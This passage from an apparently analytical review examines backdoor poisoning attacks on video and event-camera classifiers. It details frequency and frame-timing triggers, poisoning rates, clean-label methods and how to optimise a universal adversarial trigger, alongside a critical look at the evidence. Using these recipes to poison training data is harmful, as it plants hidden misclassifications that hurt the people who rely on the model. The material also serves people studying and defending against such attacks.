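The first step is to use the Fourier transform to write the clip as a sum of waves. The transform gives one component per wave, which records how much of that wave the clip contains. Each wave has a time index and two spatial indices, which show how often it oscillates over the length of the clip, down the frame and across it. A wave with time index 0 is the same in every frame, while waves with other time indices drift or flicker.

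In the second step, the attacker adds a constant δ to a chosen set I of components. Li and colleagues combined ten neighbouring time indices with 25 vertical and 25 horizontal indices chosen at random, and added 50,000 to each of the resulting 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250 components.

The third step reverses the transform to get a video back. The result contains complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, so Li and colleagues took their magnitudes. They then cut off any values outside the permitted range of 0 to 255. If b_n is the wave belonging to component n, r_n is the amount of it in the clip and Π is the final clean-up into valid pixels, the poisoned clip is

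ṽ = Π( Σ r_n·b_n + δ·Σ b_n )

where the first sum runs over all components and the second only over those in I. The first sum is just the original clip. Apart from the clean-up, then, the procedure adds the same faint video to every clip. The frequencies are a way of designing that video, and the attacker doesn't have to adapt it to the content.

Pixel values stop at 255, but a frequency component can change by 50,000 without changing any pixel by nearly that much, because the inverse transform divides the change by the number of values. For example, adding 8 to the component for a wave that oscillates once over eight frames changes a pixel by at most 1 in any frame. The inverse transform divides the 8 by eight, and the real part of the result changes the pixel by +1, +0.7, 0, −0.7, −1, −0.7, 0 and +0.7.

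A clip of 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels has about 1.6 million values per colour, so adding 50,000 to one component changes each value by at most 50,000 / 1,600,000, or about 0.03. The 6,250 waves partly cancel at most points, and the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of waves, which is about 79. This gives a typical change of about 2.5. Only the real part has much effect on the magnitude of a bright pixel, which reduces the change to about 1.7 out of 255.

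This estimate fits the image-quality scores in the paper. Li and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 42.9 decibels, averaged over small windows of the frame. This ratio expresses the average squared error on a logarithmic scale, and 42.9 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 1.8. The worst window scored 41.6 decibels, an error of roughly 2.1. On SSIM, a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the new trigger's worst window scored 0.972, compared with 0.842 for the trigger that warps each frame and 0.982 for the frame-by-frame frequency change.

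These scores support the claim that still frames look almost unchanged. They are weaker evidence that nobody would notice the trigger while the video plays, because they compare frames with their originals and do not measure flicker. Li and colleagues did not ask viewers whether they noticed the trigger.

The perturbed time indices run from 35 to 44, but a 32-frame clip has only indices 0 to 31. Li and colleagues give the same numbers in the conference version, and the appendix to the longer version repeats them and describes a test starting at index 90. We therefore can't work out how fast the trigger flickers. The estimate of its size is safer because it depends on how many components change, not on which ones.

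#### Success and cost

Li and colleagues tested the attack on UCF-101, HMDB-51 and 50 randomly chosen signs from a Greek Sign Language dataset, poisoning 20% of the whole training set. Each cell below gives the attack success rate in percent, with the clean accuracy before and after poisoning in brackets.

| Model | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Greek Sign Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 97.9 (84.5 → 81.0) | 97.6 (60.6 → 59.8) | 99.9 (95.3 → 89.6) |
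| R(2+1)D | 99.4 (77.4 → 69.9) | 99.6 (53.6 → 53.0) | 100.0 (95.6 → 91.1) |
| S3D | 96.9 (90.6 → 90.3) | 90.4 (69.3 → 67.5) | 100.0 (95.4 → 93.8) |
| I3D | 97.3 (89.0 → 87.5) | 85.0 (66.6 → 59.0) | 99.5 (94.2 → 92.2) |

Ten of the 12 success rates exceed 95%. I3D on HMDB-51 had the lowest success rate and the largest loss of accuracy, 7.6 percentage points. R(2+1)D lost almost as much on UCF-101. A victim who knows roughly what accuracy to expect might notice a loss of seven points, but someone training on a new dataset would have no baseline to compare against.

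Li and colleagues compared the frequency trigger, which is spread over time, with simpler triggers on SlowFast. The plain patch and the stripes succeeded slightly more often and reduced clean accuracy slightly less. The argument for the frequency trigger is that it is harder to see and, in their tests, was harder for defences to find.

The attack also worked with transforms other than Fourier. Two of these were a cosine transform, which uses only real-valued waves, and a wavelet transform, which uses short local patterns. Their success rates ranged from 96.5% to 99.9% across the four models on UCF-101 and HMDB-51. With I3D on HMDB-51, the cosine version reached 96.8% and the wavelet version 99.4%, both much higher than the Fourier version. They damaged R(2+1)D more on that dataset, where accuracy fell from 53.6% to 43.3% with the cosine transform and to 45.0% with wavelets. A transform made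 from random numbers still reached a 90.5% success rate on SlowFast.

TimeSformer, which compares patches of frames instead of applying 3D convolutions, was equally vulnerable on UCF-101. The Fourier version of the attack succeeded on 97.8% of clips and the cosine version on 99.9%.

#### Does the model have to compare frames?

Li and colleagues argue that "only a combination of subtle patterns in consecutive frames" can activate the backdoor, which would make the trigger truly temporal. They did not test this directly, for example by shuffling the frames of a triggered clip or leaving the trigger in just a few of them.

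The 25 vertical and 25 horizontal indices are the same for all ten time indices, so every affected frame contains a faint texture made from the same set of spatial waves. A model might learn to recognise that texture in single frames rather than how it changes over time. The backdoor also worked when the test triggers used lower time frequencies than the training triggers, which suggests that the exact frequencies were not essential.

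The change may be concentrated at the start and end of the clip. Adding the same constant to ten neighbouring time components produces ten waves that are in step at the first frame and then drift apart. Under the standard definition of the Fourier transform, they reinforce each other at the start and, because the pattern wraps around, at the end, and largely cancel in between. For a 32-frame clip, about 90% of the squared change would fall in the first three frames and the last two. Li and colleagues give no frame-by-frame scores that would confirm or refute this.

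The results for the wavelet version support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues chose wavelets that each span only two neighbouring frames, yet this version was among their most successful, so a model evidently doesn't need a wave that runs the length of the clip. The experiments show convincingly that video classifiers learn very faint patterns placed in a block of frames, but they don't establish how much of the learning depends on time.

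### Changing only the timing

Two papers from 2026 describe triggers with no spatial pattern. Both use event cameras, in which each pixel records a separate event when its brightness rises or falls, instead of the camera taking full pictures at regular intervals. Each event includes the position, time and direction of the change. Software then counts the events in consecutive time steps, producing something like a short video. The classifiers are spiking neural networks, whose units send signals only as brief pulses.

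Miah, Vu and Bi (2026), in *T-Backdoor*, used recordings divided into ten steps, which they call frames. Their triggers only choose which original frame appears at each position. If σ(t) is the number of the frame shown at step t, the triggered recording is

x̂(t) = x(σ(t))

To change the speed by a factor r, the attacker sets σ(t), the frame shown at position t, to r·t, rounded down and capped at the last frame. In a ten-frame clip numbered from 0, double speed shows frames 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, then frame 9 five times. Half speed shows frames 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. A delay of two steps shows frame 0 three times, then frames 1 to 7. The mildest reordering trigger swaps frames 0 and 5 and leaves the rest in place.

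Miah and colleagues relabelled the altered recordings and poisoned 10% of the whole training set. Nearly every setting gave an attack success rate close to 100% on all three datasets. The main exception was speeding recordings up by a factor of only 1.2, which is hard to tell from normal speed but still reached 96% to 98%. Clean accuracy stayed the same on N-MNIST, an event-camera version of a dataset of handwritten digits. On the other two datasets, CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101, it usually fell by one to three points, though it fell by about nine points on N-Caltech101 when the attack swapped five pairs of frames.

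In another experiment, Miah and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training set to teach one network to link different settings of the same trigger to different target classes. With five delays and five target classes, the average success rate was above 99% on every dataset, so the network had learned to distinguish the delays by length. The average was lower with five speeds, ranging from 66% to 98%, and lower still with five reorderings, at 58% to 68%.

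Swapping frames cannot change the total number of events, so a defender who checks only that total will not notice the swap. Miah and colleagues also report a difference of exactly zero in how events are distributed over the frames. This result is harder to explain, because swapping a busy frame with a quiet one should change the distribution.

Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, kept all labels correct and altered only recordings of the target class. They changed the time of each event but not its position or direction. One trigger squeezed all events into a short burst, another moved them towards the beginning, and a third shifted the recording in time, moving the part that ran past the end to the start. Adding up the events over time gives exactly the same image for the altered recording as for the original.

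The burst and the early loading often worked. In five of six combinations of dataset and network, at least one of them succeeded on every test recording from another class. The shift mostly failed, with a highest success rate of 22%, on N-MNIST, and at most 5% everywhere else.

Riaño and colleagues included an unpoisoned baseline, which most work on ordinary video lacks. They tested the three triggers on a clean N-MNIST network, which assigned at most 1.18% of the triggered recordings to the target class. After poisoning, the burst succeeded on 100%, so practically all of its effect came from training.

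Their explanation lies in how a spiking unit works. The unit keeps a running charge H, which at each step is

H[t] = β·V[t − 1] + X[t]

where X is the new input, V is the charge left from the previous step and β is a number below 1 that makes it leak away. The unit fires when H passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, β is 0.5 and two inputs of 0.6 arrive. If they arrive together, the charge is 1.2 and the unit fires. If they arrive one step apart, the first has leaked to 0.3 and the total is only 0.9, so the unit stays silent. A burst makes many inputs coincide and leaves a distinctive response that training can link to the label. A shift leaves most of the gaps between events as they were.

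Two differences between the attacks may explain the near-perfect success of Miah and colleagues' delay, which seems to conflict with this account. Their delay repeats the first frame, creating an artificial standstill, while the shift with wraparound repeats nothing. Miah and colleagues also changed the labels, which trains the network much more strongly to rely on the trigger. The experiments don't separate the effects of these two differences.

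These results may not transfer to action recognition. N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101 all derive from still images, so the order of events carries little information about the correct class and an attacker can disturb it with little downside. The closest match is DVS-Gesture, a hand-gesture dataset in which Riaño and colleagues poisoned half of the target class. The burst trigger succeeded on 84% of recordings with a convolutional network and on 100% with a transformer. But the transformer's clean accuracy fell from 93% to 70%, a drop any victim would notice. It fell to 68% with the shift trigger, even though that trigger hardly worked, so learning the backdoor can't fully explain the loss.

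Ordinary video classifiers have no leaking charge, but their filters and comparisons across frames could in principle detect an unusual speed or order. Among the attacks on ordinary video, frame lag is the closest to a pure timing trigger. It worked on I3D, SlowFast and TSM, which is the best evidence that such models can learn one.

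## Why the model errs only when the trigger is present

Video classifiers have learned triggers as different as patches, flicker and stuttering frames through ordinary training. In a relabelling attack, each of these triggers appears almost only in clips that carry the target label. A model with two features is enough to show how this correlation produces a backdoor and why clean clips don't reveal it.

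### A model with two features

Suppose a classifier only has to decide whether a clip belongs to the target class, "ApplyEyeMakeup". It receives two numbers. The content c is positive for clips that show someone applying make-up and negative for other clips. The trigger feature τ is 1 if the clip contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The model computes a score s and converts it into the probability p of the target class:

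s = w·c + u·τ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts the weights w and u. Let y be 1 for clips labelled as make-up and 0 for all others. With the cross-entropy loss, each clip pushes the two weights in proportion to

push on w = (y − p)·c

push on u = (y − p)·τ

A clean clip has τ = 0, so its push on the trigger weight u is zero whatever the model predicts. A relabelled clip has τ = 1 and y = 1, so its push on u is 1 − p, which is always positive and therefore raises u.

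The relabelled clips also shift w in the wrong direction, because they have negative content and a positive label. But if the attacker has poisoned 10% of the training set, there are nine clean clips for every relabelled one, and most of them shift w back. A more realistic model would have many content features, such as bows, skis and swimming pools. The relabelled clips would then spread their effect over all these features, and the clean clips would outweigh them on each one.

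Suppose training ends with a content score w·c of −4 for an archery clip and a trigger weight u of +8. Without the trigger, the clip's score is −4 and the probability of the target class is 0.018. With the trigger, the score is +4 and the probability is 0.982. If the attacker relabelled this clip, learning the trigger has cut the loss on the triggered version from about 4.0 to 0.018. The loss on the clean version is unchanged because u has no effect when τ is 0, so u cannot be measured by testing the model on clean clips.

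The push on u fades as the model fits the relabelled clips. For the archery clip, it falls from 0.982 when u is 0 to 0.5 when u is 4 and 0.018 when u is 8. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that, in logistic regression and related models, success with a fixed test trigger rises to a peak and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger. If the trigger is twice as strong in training, so that τ is 2, the score already reaches +4 when u is 4, and the push has almost gone. A test trigger of normal strength then adds only 4, which leaves the probability at 0.5. Flynn and colleagues saw the same pattern in ResNet-18, a deep image network, trained on two classes of small photographs with 5% of the training set poisoned.

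### From two features to a deep network

The two-feature model receives τ as an input, but a video network receives millions of pixel values and has to learn to detect the trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives an exact solution for a model that does a small part of this. The model combines a linear score with one extra unit, which squares its response to a particular direction in the data. After training on clean data, the unit has a weight of zero. Training on poisoned data turns it into a trigger detector, whose weight grows in proportion to the poisoned share when that share is small.

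In most of the analysis, Seddik and Seddik make the idealised assumption that the unit's direction is aligned exactly with the trigger. When they learned the direction through training instead, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum.

The detector makes weak triggers much easier to learn. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the purely linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong to keep the same success rate, while the model with the detector needs one about three times as strong. On data modelled on handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with the detector and 15% without it. A deep network therefore probably learns a faint trigger more easily than the two-feature model predicts.

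The two-feature model also adds the same amount to the score of every triggered clip. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested something close to this in a poisoned ResNet-18. They measured the average shift that the trigger caused in internal features, then added growing fractions of that shift to the features of 100 clean images. The average probability of the target class followed the S-shaped curve of the logistic formula, rising from about 7% with no shift to 90% at six tenths of the shift and almost 100% at the full shift. In the middle of the curve, the probability varied widely between images, as it would in the two-feature model if their content scores differed.

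The weights w and u are separate, but a deep network uses many of the same filters for the action and the trigger, so learning the trigger can interfere with recognizing actions. For example, R(2+1)D lost 7.5 points of clean accuracy on UCF-101 when trained on data poisoned with Li and colleagues' frequency trigger.

### Testing the explanation

The explanation assumes that the trigger consistently appears with one label, the model can detect it easily, clean clips don't contain it, and the model has spare capacity. Most of the direct tests use still images.

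#### Consistency

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) added a small red square to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed those images' labels and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset. The number of poisoned images in each half varied by chance. The more a half contained, the more strongly the model trained on it assigned triggered images to the target class, while output on clean images stayed the same. Both results fit the formulas for w and u.

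In one experiment with 5% poisoning, extra poisoned images made no difference when the researchers trained on half of the dataset, but they did have an effect when the researchers trained on 30%. The larger samples probably already contained enough poisoned images for the gradient on the trigger weight to have become small.

The trigger's pixels can differ each time, but the features that the network extracts from them must be consistent. Hammoud and colleagues succeeded with random noise that changed in every frame, and Abad and colleagues trained image models to respond to triggers that differed from image to image.

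#### Ease of detection

Li and colleagues followed four video models through their first five passes over the training data. They concluded that R(2+1)D learned the backdoor before the real task because it was more susceptible than the other networks. This would fit the idea that a trigger is easier to learn than an action.

However, a high attack success rate early in training may not mean that the model has learned the backdoor. At the 20% poisoning rate used in the main experiments, the target class makes up about a fifth of the training set, and an average other class makes up less than 1%. A model that has learned only these frequencies would assign every clip to the target class, with or without the trigger. Its attack success rate would be perfect and its clean accuracy very low, just as if it had learned the backdoor first. The number of untriggered clips assigned to the target class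 would distinguish the two cases, but Li and colleagues don't report it.

The result at a lower poisoning rate is better evidence. With 1% of the whole training set poisoned, the target class is only about twice its usual size, yet the attack succeeded on around 80% of clips with R(2+1)D. The other three networks hardly learned the trigger at that rate, so how easy a trigger is to learn depends on the network as well as the trigger.

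Research on images supports the same conclusion. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a network with two branches, one designed to pick up shortcuts. The two branches had gradients of about equal size at the start of training. Over the first six passes through the training data, the shortcut branch became dominant for poisoned images in all eight attacks tested, while the balance for clean images did not change. The paper's explanation is that a constant trigger makes the gradients of poisoned images add up instead of cancelling out. This experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary networks because the branch was built to attract shortcuts.

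Models tend to learn the trigger first, but not in every attack. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) compares six attacks by measuring how much information a network's internal features carry as training proceeds. Poisoned examples developed differently from clean classes at certain stages, but their development also varied between attacks.

#### Absence from clean clips

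In the two-feature model, the trigger has a weaker effect if some ordinary clips also contain it. Suppose the trigger is frame lag and some clean clips of other actions stutter. These clips have τ = 1 and y = 0, so training on them lowers u, while training on the relabelled clips raises it. u stops changing when the average probability p over all the stuttering clips equals the share of them that carry the target label. That average is 95% with 950 relabelled clips and 50 correctly labelled ones, but 50% with 950 of each.

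Abad and colleagues ran a similar test on image models that already had a backdoor. They continued training the models on triggered images with their correct labels. For most triggers, this lowered the attack success rate to close to chance, as the formula for u predicts. It worked less well for one type of trigger that varied from image to image.

The trigger pattern doesn't have to be completely absent from the clean data. Flynn and colleagues showed that, in their linear models, a trigger of a given strength has the most influence when it lies along the direction in which clean data vary least. They found the same tendency in ResNet-18. Clean examples do little to constrain the model along such a direction.

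#### Spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) formalised spare capacity as memorisation capacity, the number of separate groups of unusual inputs that a type of model can label in any way without changing its predictions on normal data. They proved that, when there are two classes and the model can fit the clean data perfectly, a backdoor is possible if this capacity is at least one for the inputs that the attacker can create, and impossible if it is zero.

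The two-feature model has the necessary capacity because its clean clips all lie on the line τ = 0, so u can take any value without changing their predictions. More generally, if a linear classifier takes d input features but the clean data occupy only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s.

Manoj and Blum also give an example in which no backdoor is possible. The clean data fill a solid convex region, the classifier is a flat boundary through a fixed point, and the attacker can't create inputs outside the region. Any turn of the boundary then changes the predictions for some clean data, so the model can't learn a trigger without also making errors on clean data.

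Video differs greatly from that example. A clip of the usual size contains about 4.8 million numbers, while UCF-101 has fewer than 10,000 training clips, which can span at most that many dimensions. This suggests plenty of room for a trigger, although the count applies strictly only to a linear classifier working on pixels. The theorem also covers only what a model could learn, not how much accuracy it would lose in training. R(2+1)D's loss of 7.5 points suggests that a backdoor may reduce a network's clean accuracy even if the network has room for both tasks.

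### Collateral damage

The two-feature model responds only to one trigger because τ must be 0 or 1. Real networks are less exact. Li and colleagues found that frequencies they had not used in training also activated the backdoor, an effect they call "collateral damage".

The poisoned training clips contained changes at time indices 35 to 44. For the test, this block of ten indices was moved up and down the scale, with the same spatial pattern and no retraining. Lower frequencies activated the backdoor in all four networks. At higher frequencies, the attack's success gradually declined. It dropped quickly for SlowFast once the indices passed 50, but stayed high for R(2+1)D.

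Li and colleagues blame the steps that turn the altered clip back into valid video, such as clipping. Clipping at 255 cuts off the top of a wave in a bright area. For example, suppose a pixel has the value 254 and the wave changes it by +2, +1.4, 0, −1.4, −2, −1.4, 0 and +1.4 over eight frames. The wave alone would leave the average at 254, but the three highest values exceed 255, and clipping them lowers the average to about 253.8. This slight darkening is a change at frequency zero that the attacker didn't choose. The flattened wave also contains other new frequencies. The model may learn to associate these side effects with the target class.

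Clipping could well contribute to the unintended activation, but Li and colleagues did not isolate its effect, for example by training on clips without any pixels near the limits. The trigger changes a typical pixel by only about two levels, so clipping affects only very dark and very bright areas. They repeated the test on SlowFast with the cosine version of the trigger, and the unintended activation was strongest at middle frequencies instead of low ones. This result shows that the choice of transform matters, but not that clipping is the cause.

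The results could also be explained more simply if the networks had learned the trigger's faint texture from single frames. All the test triggers shared that texture, whatever their time frequencies. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by keeping the time frequencies and changing the spatial pattern.

Abad and colleagues found that small changes that look unlike the trigger can also activate a backdoor in image models. They searched for changes that shifted the network's internal features in the same direction as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, these changes made the network predict the target class for 92% to 100% of images. They conclude that a backdoor is a region in the network's feature space that many different patterns can reach.

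Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on unpoisoned networks, where they succeeded at a rate close to chance. But they calculated the alternative changes separately for each image, and similar calculations can make a clean network err too. Without the same search on a clean model, it is hard to say how much of the alternative changes' success depends on the backdoor. When they searched for changes that would cause any error, the target class was among the least common results, so ordinary mistakes don't usually activate the backdoor.

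"Only when the trigger is present" is accurate for normal clips but too strong in general, because a backdoored video classifier may also respond to patterns related to the trigger, including some that the attacker didn't intend.

### Why an unpoisoned baseline is needed

A model without a backdoor can also put a triggered clip in the target class. Bhalerao and colleagues tested their brightness wave on poisoned models and on a model trained on clean data. When the flicker was strong enough, the clean model also classified some recordings as live people. The researchers suggest that the flicker distorted the video enough to cause these mistakes.

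Their classifier has only two classes, so every mistake on a recording counts as a successful attack. With 101 classes, mistakes spread evenly over the 100 wrong classes would land on the target class only 1% of the time. But mistakes may be spread very unevenly, because an alteration can resemble one class more than the others. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of adding a tennis ball to a picture, which can make a clean image classifier choose "tennis ball". *EX-RAY* (2021) calls such patterns natural triggers and shows one that resembles the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird. On video, blur might similarly make a classifier favour a class with fast movement.

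Seddik and Seddik give a formula for the success rate of a trigger on a clean model in their two-class setting:

clean-model success rate = Φ(−S − Aρ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. S is the distance of a typical example from the class boundary and A is the size of the trigger, both measured in units of the random spread within a class. The number ρ ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative if the trigger points towards the target class. With S = 1.5 and an unrelated trigger (ρ = 0), the success rate is 6.7%, the model's ordinary error rate. If the trigger has size 3 and ρ is −0.5, the rate is 50% without any poisoned examples. Seddik and Seddik note that "this is not a backdoor".

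To measure how much of a trigger's success comes from poisoning, researchers train a second model with the same architecture and settings on clean data. They then test both models on the same triggered clips and count how many each assigns to the target class. If the trigger succeeds on 90% of clips with the poisoned model and 40% with the clean one, poisoning has added 50 percentage points. Clean accuracy can't replace this test because it is measured only on clips without the trigger.

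False labels can also raise the success rate even when the trigger has no effect. In Seddik and Seddik's theory, relabelling 10% of one class with a trigger of zero strength raises the share of that class assigned to the target from 6.7% to about 10.4%. Testing a clean model doesn't reveal this effect, so a complete comparison also includes the number of untriggered clips that the poisoned model assigns to the target class.

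Li and colleagues did not report how often their trigger fooled clean models. In the test with 1% poisoning, the trigger seldom worked on SlowFast, S3D or I3D, so it probably does little to clean versions of these networks. The same inference doesn't hold for R(2+1)D, because the attack already succeeded on about 80% of clips in that test. Li and colleagues suggest that this network may be more vulnerable to adversarial changes in general. If so, a weakness that existed before the poisoning could partly explain why it seemed to learn the backdoor so quickly and why it responded to unfamiliar frequencies.

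## Planting a trigger without changing labels

In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to clips that belong to the target class and leaves every label unchanged. If the target class is "ApplyEyeMakeup", all the poisoned clips show someone applying eye make-up. Later, the attacker adds the same trigger to a clip of archery, and the attack succeeds if the model outputs "ApplyEyeMakeup".

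Planting a trigger without changing labels is much harder than relabelling, but it avoids false labels, which a reviewer can find. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed how easily false labels can be found in a set of still images. They poisoned and relabelled 100 images in a training set of 50,000, then used a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images to compute the loss of every image in the set. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

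Correct labels therefore matter mainly to an outside contributor or a data collector, whose clips someone may check.

### Why correct labels weaken the trigger

In the model with one content weight and one trigger weight, a relabelled archery clip at first pushes the trigger weight up by 0.982. A genuine make-up clip with a content score of +4 pushes it up by only 0.018, about one fiftieth as much, because the push is 1 − p and the content alone already gives the target class a probability p of 0.982.

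An attacker who keeps the labels correct also has fewer clips to work with. In this simple model, 30 correctly labelled clips together push the trigger weight about 1/1,700 as much as 950 relabelled ones.

The comparison assumes that the model can already recognise make-up. Before any training, p is 0.5 for both clips and the pushes are equal, so a trigger could gain some weight early on. That period is probably short for a video classifier that starts from weights trained on Kinetics-400, because it already has useful features for human actions.

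Experiments with plain triggers are consistent with this account. When Turner and colleagues added an ordinary patch to 25% of the target class's images and kept the labels, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the target classes they tried. Zhao and colleagues' plain patches also failed on video.

Bhalerao and colleagues had slightly more success with their wave of brightness. Without relabelling, they had to poison at least 20% of the live sequences to see a clear effect. Their best success rate was just over 50%, with half of the live sequences poisoned and the wave three times as strong in testing as in training. Faster waves and a stronger training signal had helped when they changed the labels, but no longer helped reliably. The 50% may overstate the effect of the poisoning, since a strong flicker sometimes fooled their unpoisoned model too.

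An attacker could increase the push by using clips that are harder to classify. If the model gave a poisoned clip a probability of only 0.6, the push would be 0.4, 22 times as large as for the easy make-up clip. The attacker can look for clips that are naturally this hard, or make clips harder by disturbing their content in ways a person would not notice. The attacker can also choose a trigger that a clean model already associates with the target class, so that its weight starts above zero.

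Turner and colleagues altered the content of images in two ways. First, they used a generative network to blend an image slightly with one from another class. Second, they computed small pixel changes that raised a trained classifier's loss. Zhao and colleagues applied the second method to video as a baseline.

### A trigger computed from a clean model

Zhao and colleagues combined disturbed content with a trigger that a clean model mistakes for the target class.

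Once the clean model is trained, the attacker places a square of random values in the bottom right corner and searches for the pattern t that minimises

Σ −log p(target class | x̃_i)

The sum runs over clips x_i from all the other classes, and x̃_i is clip x_i with the pattern t in the square. This is the usual training loss, except that the model's weights stay fixed and the pattern changes. At each step, the attacker takes ten random clips, calculates whether raising or lowering each value in the pattern would reduce their average loss, and changes the value slightly in that direction. The pattern after 2,000 steps is the universal adversarial trigger. It occupies the same corner in every frame but looks different from frame to frame.

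The attacker next disturbs some genuine clips of the target class, changing each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of disturbance. The "uniform" disturbance makes the clean model give every class about the same probability, roughly 1% each on UCF-101. The "targeted" disturbance raises the clean model's loss on the correct class, so that the model confidently predicts some other action. Its formula moves the clip away from the target class, although the name is confusing and one passage in the paper describes the change as going towards that class.

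Finally, the attacker adds the trigger to the perturbed clips and puts them back into the training set with their original labels. At test time, the attacker adds only the trigger to a clip.

#### Results on ten target classes

The main test used I3D on UCF-101, with a 20 × 20 pixel patch and 30% of the target class poisoned. For "ApplyEyeMakeup", that meant 30 of 101 clips. The attack succeeded on 82.2% of clips from other classes, compared with 1.1% for the earlier image method. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other target classes. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

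| Target class | Earlier image method | Universal adversarial trigger |
|---|---|---|
| ApplyEyeMakeup | 1.1 | 82.2 |
| Biking | 0.5 | 76.2 |
| Clean and jerk | 0.0 | 87.5 |
| Frisbee catch | 3.8 | 88.0 |
| Horse race | 0.1 | 70.2 |
| Long jump | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| Playing dhol (a drum) | 2.9 | 91.3 |
| Punch | 0.6 | 82.5 |
| Skiing | 0.0 | 81.7 |
| Tai chi | 2.6 | 86.0 |

The average is 82%, so the result for the first class was not due to luck. Zhao and colleagues saw no obvious loss of clean accuracy and, in some cases, a small gain.

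Larger patches worked better, with a success rate of 61.2% at 16 × 16 pixels and 93.7% at 28 × 28. The paper gives the area of the smaller patch as 0.005% of the frame, but 256 of 50,176 pixels is 0.5%. The paper's figure is apparently the fraction 0.005 with a percent sign added by mistake. It probably makes the same mistake when it reports a 68.1% success rate with 0.001% of the whole dataset poisoned. On UCF-101, 0.001% would be a tenth of one clip, whereas 0.1% would be about ten clips.

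#### Which part does the work?

Zhao and colleagues also tested every combination of three triggers and three treatments of the content. Each cell gives the success rate in percent on UCF-101, then on HMDB-51.

| Trigger | Content left alone | Targeted disturbance | Uniform disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 1.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Random patch, new in every frame | 2.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 4.1 | 1.7 / 0.0 |
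| Universal adversarial trigger | 61.1 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 81.0 | 76.9 / 81.7 |

The choice of trigger matters most. The universal trigger alone reached 61.1% on UCF-101, and disturbing the content added 12 to 21 percentage points across the two datasets.

The disturbance barely helped the fixed patch, which is hard to reconcile with the two-feature model. If a disturbed clip pushes the trigger weight about as much as a relabelled clip does, 30 such clips should have taught the victim's model something about the patch. Guo and colleagues, who later used the same kind of disturbance, suggest that the attacker hides the features a clean model uses, but the victim's model trains on the disturbed clips and may learn different features for the class. The clips would then be easy to classify again, and the push would be small.

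### How much of the success needs poisoning?

The only trigger that worked in this experiment was one the attacker had computed to fool a clean model, so part of its 82.2% success rate may not come from poisoning. Zhao and colleagues do not report the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model in their text or tables.

The two-feature model strengthens this doubt. Suppose the universal trigger already adds 3 to the score of any clip. A genuine make-up clip with the trigger then scores +7 instead of +4, and its push on the trigger weight falls from 0.018 to 0.0009. Training therefore strengthens a trigger even less when it already resembles the target class. Poisoning might still help preserve the trigger's effect, since the victim's model is trained separately and could otherwise lose the features that the trigger exploits.

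Zhao and colleagues' account of different poisoning rates doesn't settle how much of the attack's success comes from poisoning. They report that success stayed above 60% when they poisoned between 20% and 70% of the target class and dropped sharply outside that range. A sharp drop below 20% would suggest that poisoning accounts for much of the success, but the 68.1% success rate from poisoning about ten clips, or 10% of the class, contradicts such a drop. The axis on their graph of these results starts at zero poisoning, but they do not discuss that end of the graph.

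Research on still images includes the missing comparison between a clean and a poisoned model. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network to compute a different faint trigger for each image, spread over the whole picture. The trigger hides the true content of target-class images and pushes a clean model towards the target class on other images. They poisoned 5% of a ten-class training set, or about half of the target class, then tested the same triggers on a clean and a poisoned ResNet-18.

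| Largest change to a pixel value (out of 255) | Success on clean model (%) | Success on poisoned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.5 | 36.1 |
| 15 | 41.6 | 85.5 |
| 20 | 42.9 | 89.3 |
| 25 | 45.7 | 95.5 |
| 30 | 41.4 | 99.0 |

Poisoning added between 13 and 58 percentage points to the attack's success rate. Before any poisoning, the weakest trigger already achieved about two thirds of its final success rate, and the strongest a little over 40%. These proportions may not hold for Zhao and colleagues' attack, which uses a small patch, one pattern for all clips and 101 classes. But they show that much of an optimised trigger's success can come from weaknesses in the clean model, and that clean-label poisoning can still add a great deal.

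The one relevant comparison on video is in *Stealthy 3D Poisoning Attack on Video Recognition Models*, where Xie, Yan and Hong (2022) tried Zhao and colleagues' attack when the attacker and the victim used different networks, one I3D and the other C3D, an older network that also uses three-dimensional filters. The success rate was at most 12%. The change of network should have mattered less if poisoning alone had taught the victim's model the trigger. However, the victim trained only the final part of the network, which left little opportunity to learn a new trigger, so full training might have given a higher rate.

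#### Poisoning the whole class

In a relabelling attack, poisoning more clips generally strengthens the link between trigger and label. Zhao and colleagues left the labels unchanged and found the opposite at high poisoning rates. When they added the trigger to every clip in the target class and to no others, the attack's success rate fell to nearly 0%.

The proposed explanation is that the trigger imitates features that a clean model associates with the target class. If few clean clips remain, the new model hardly learns those features. It relies on other features that are easier to detect than the trigger, and the trigger no longer leads it to predict the target class.

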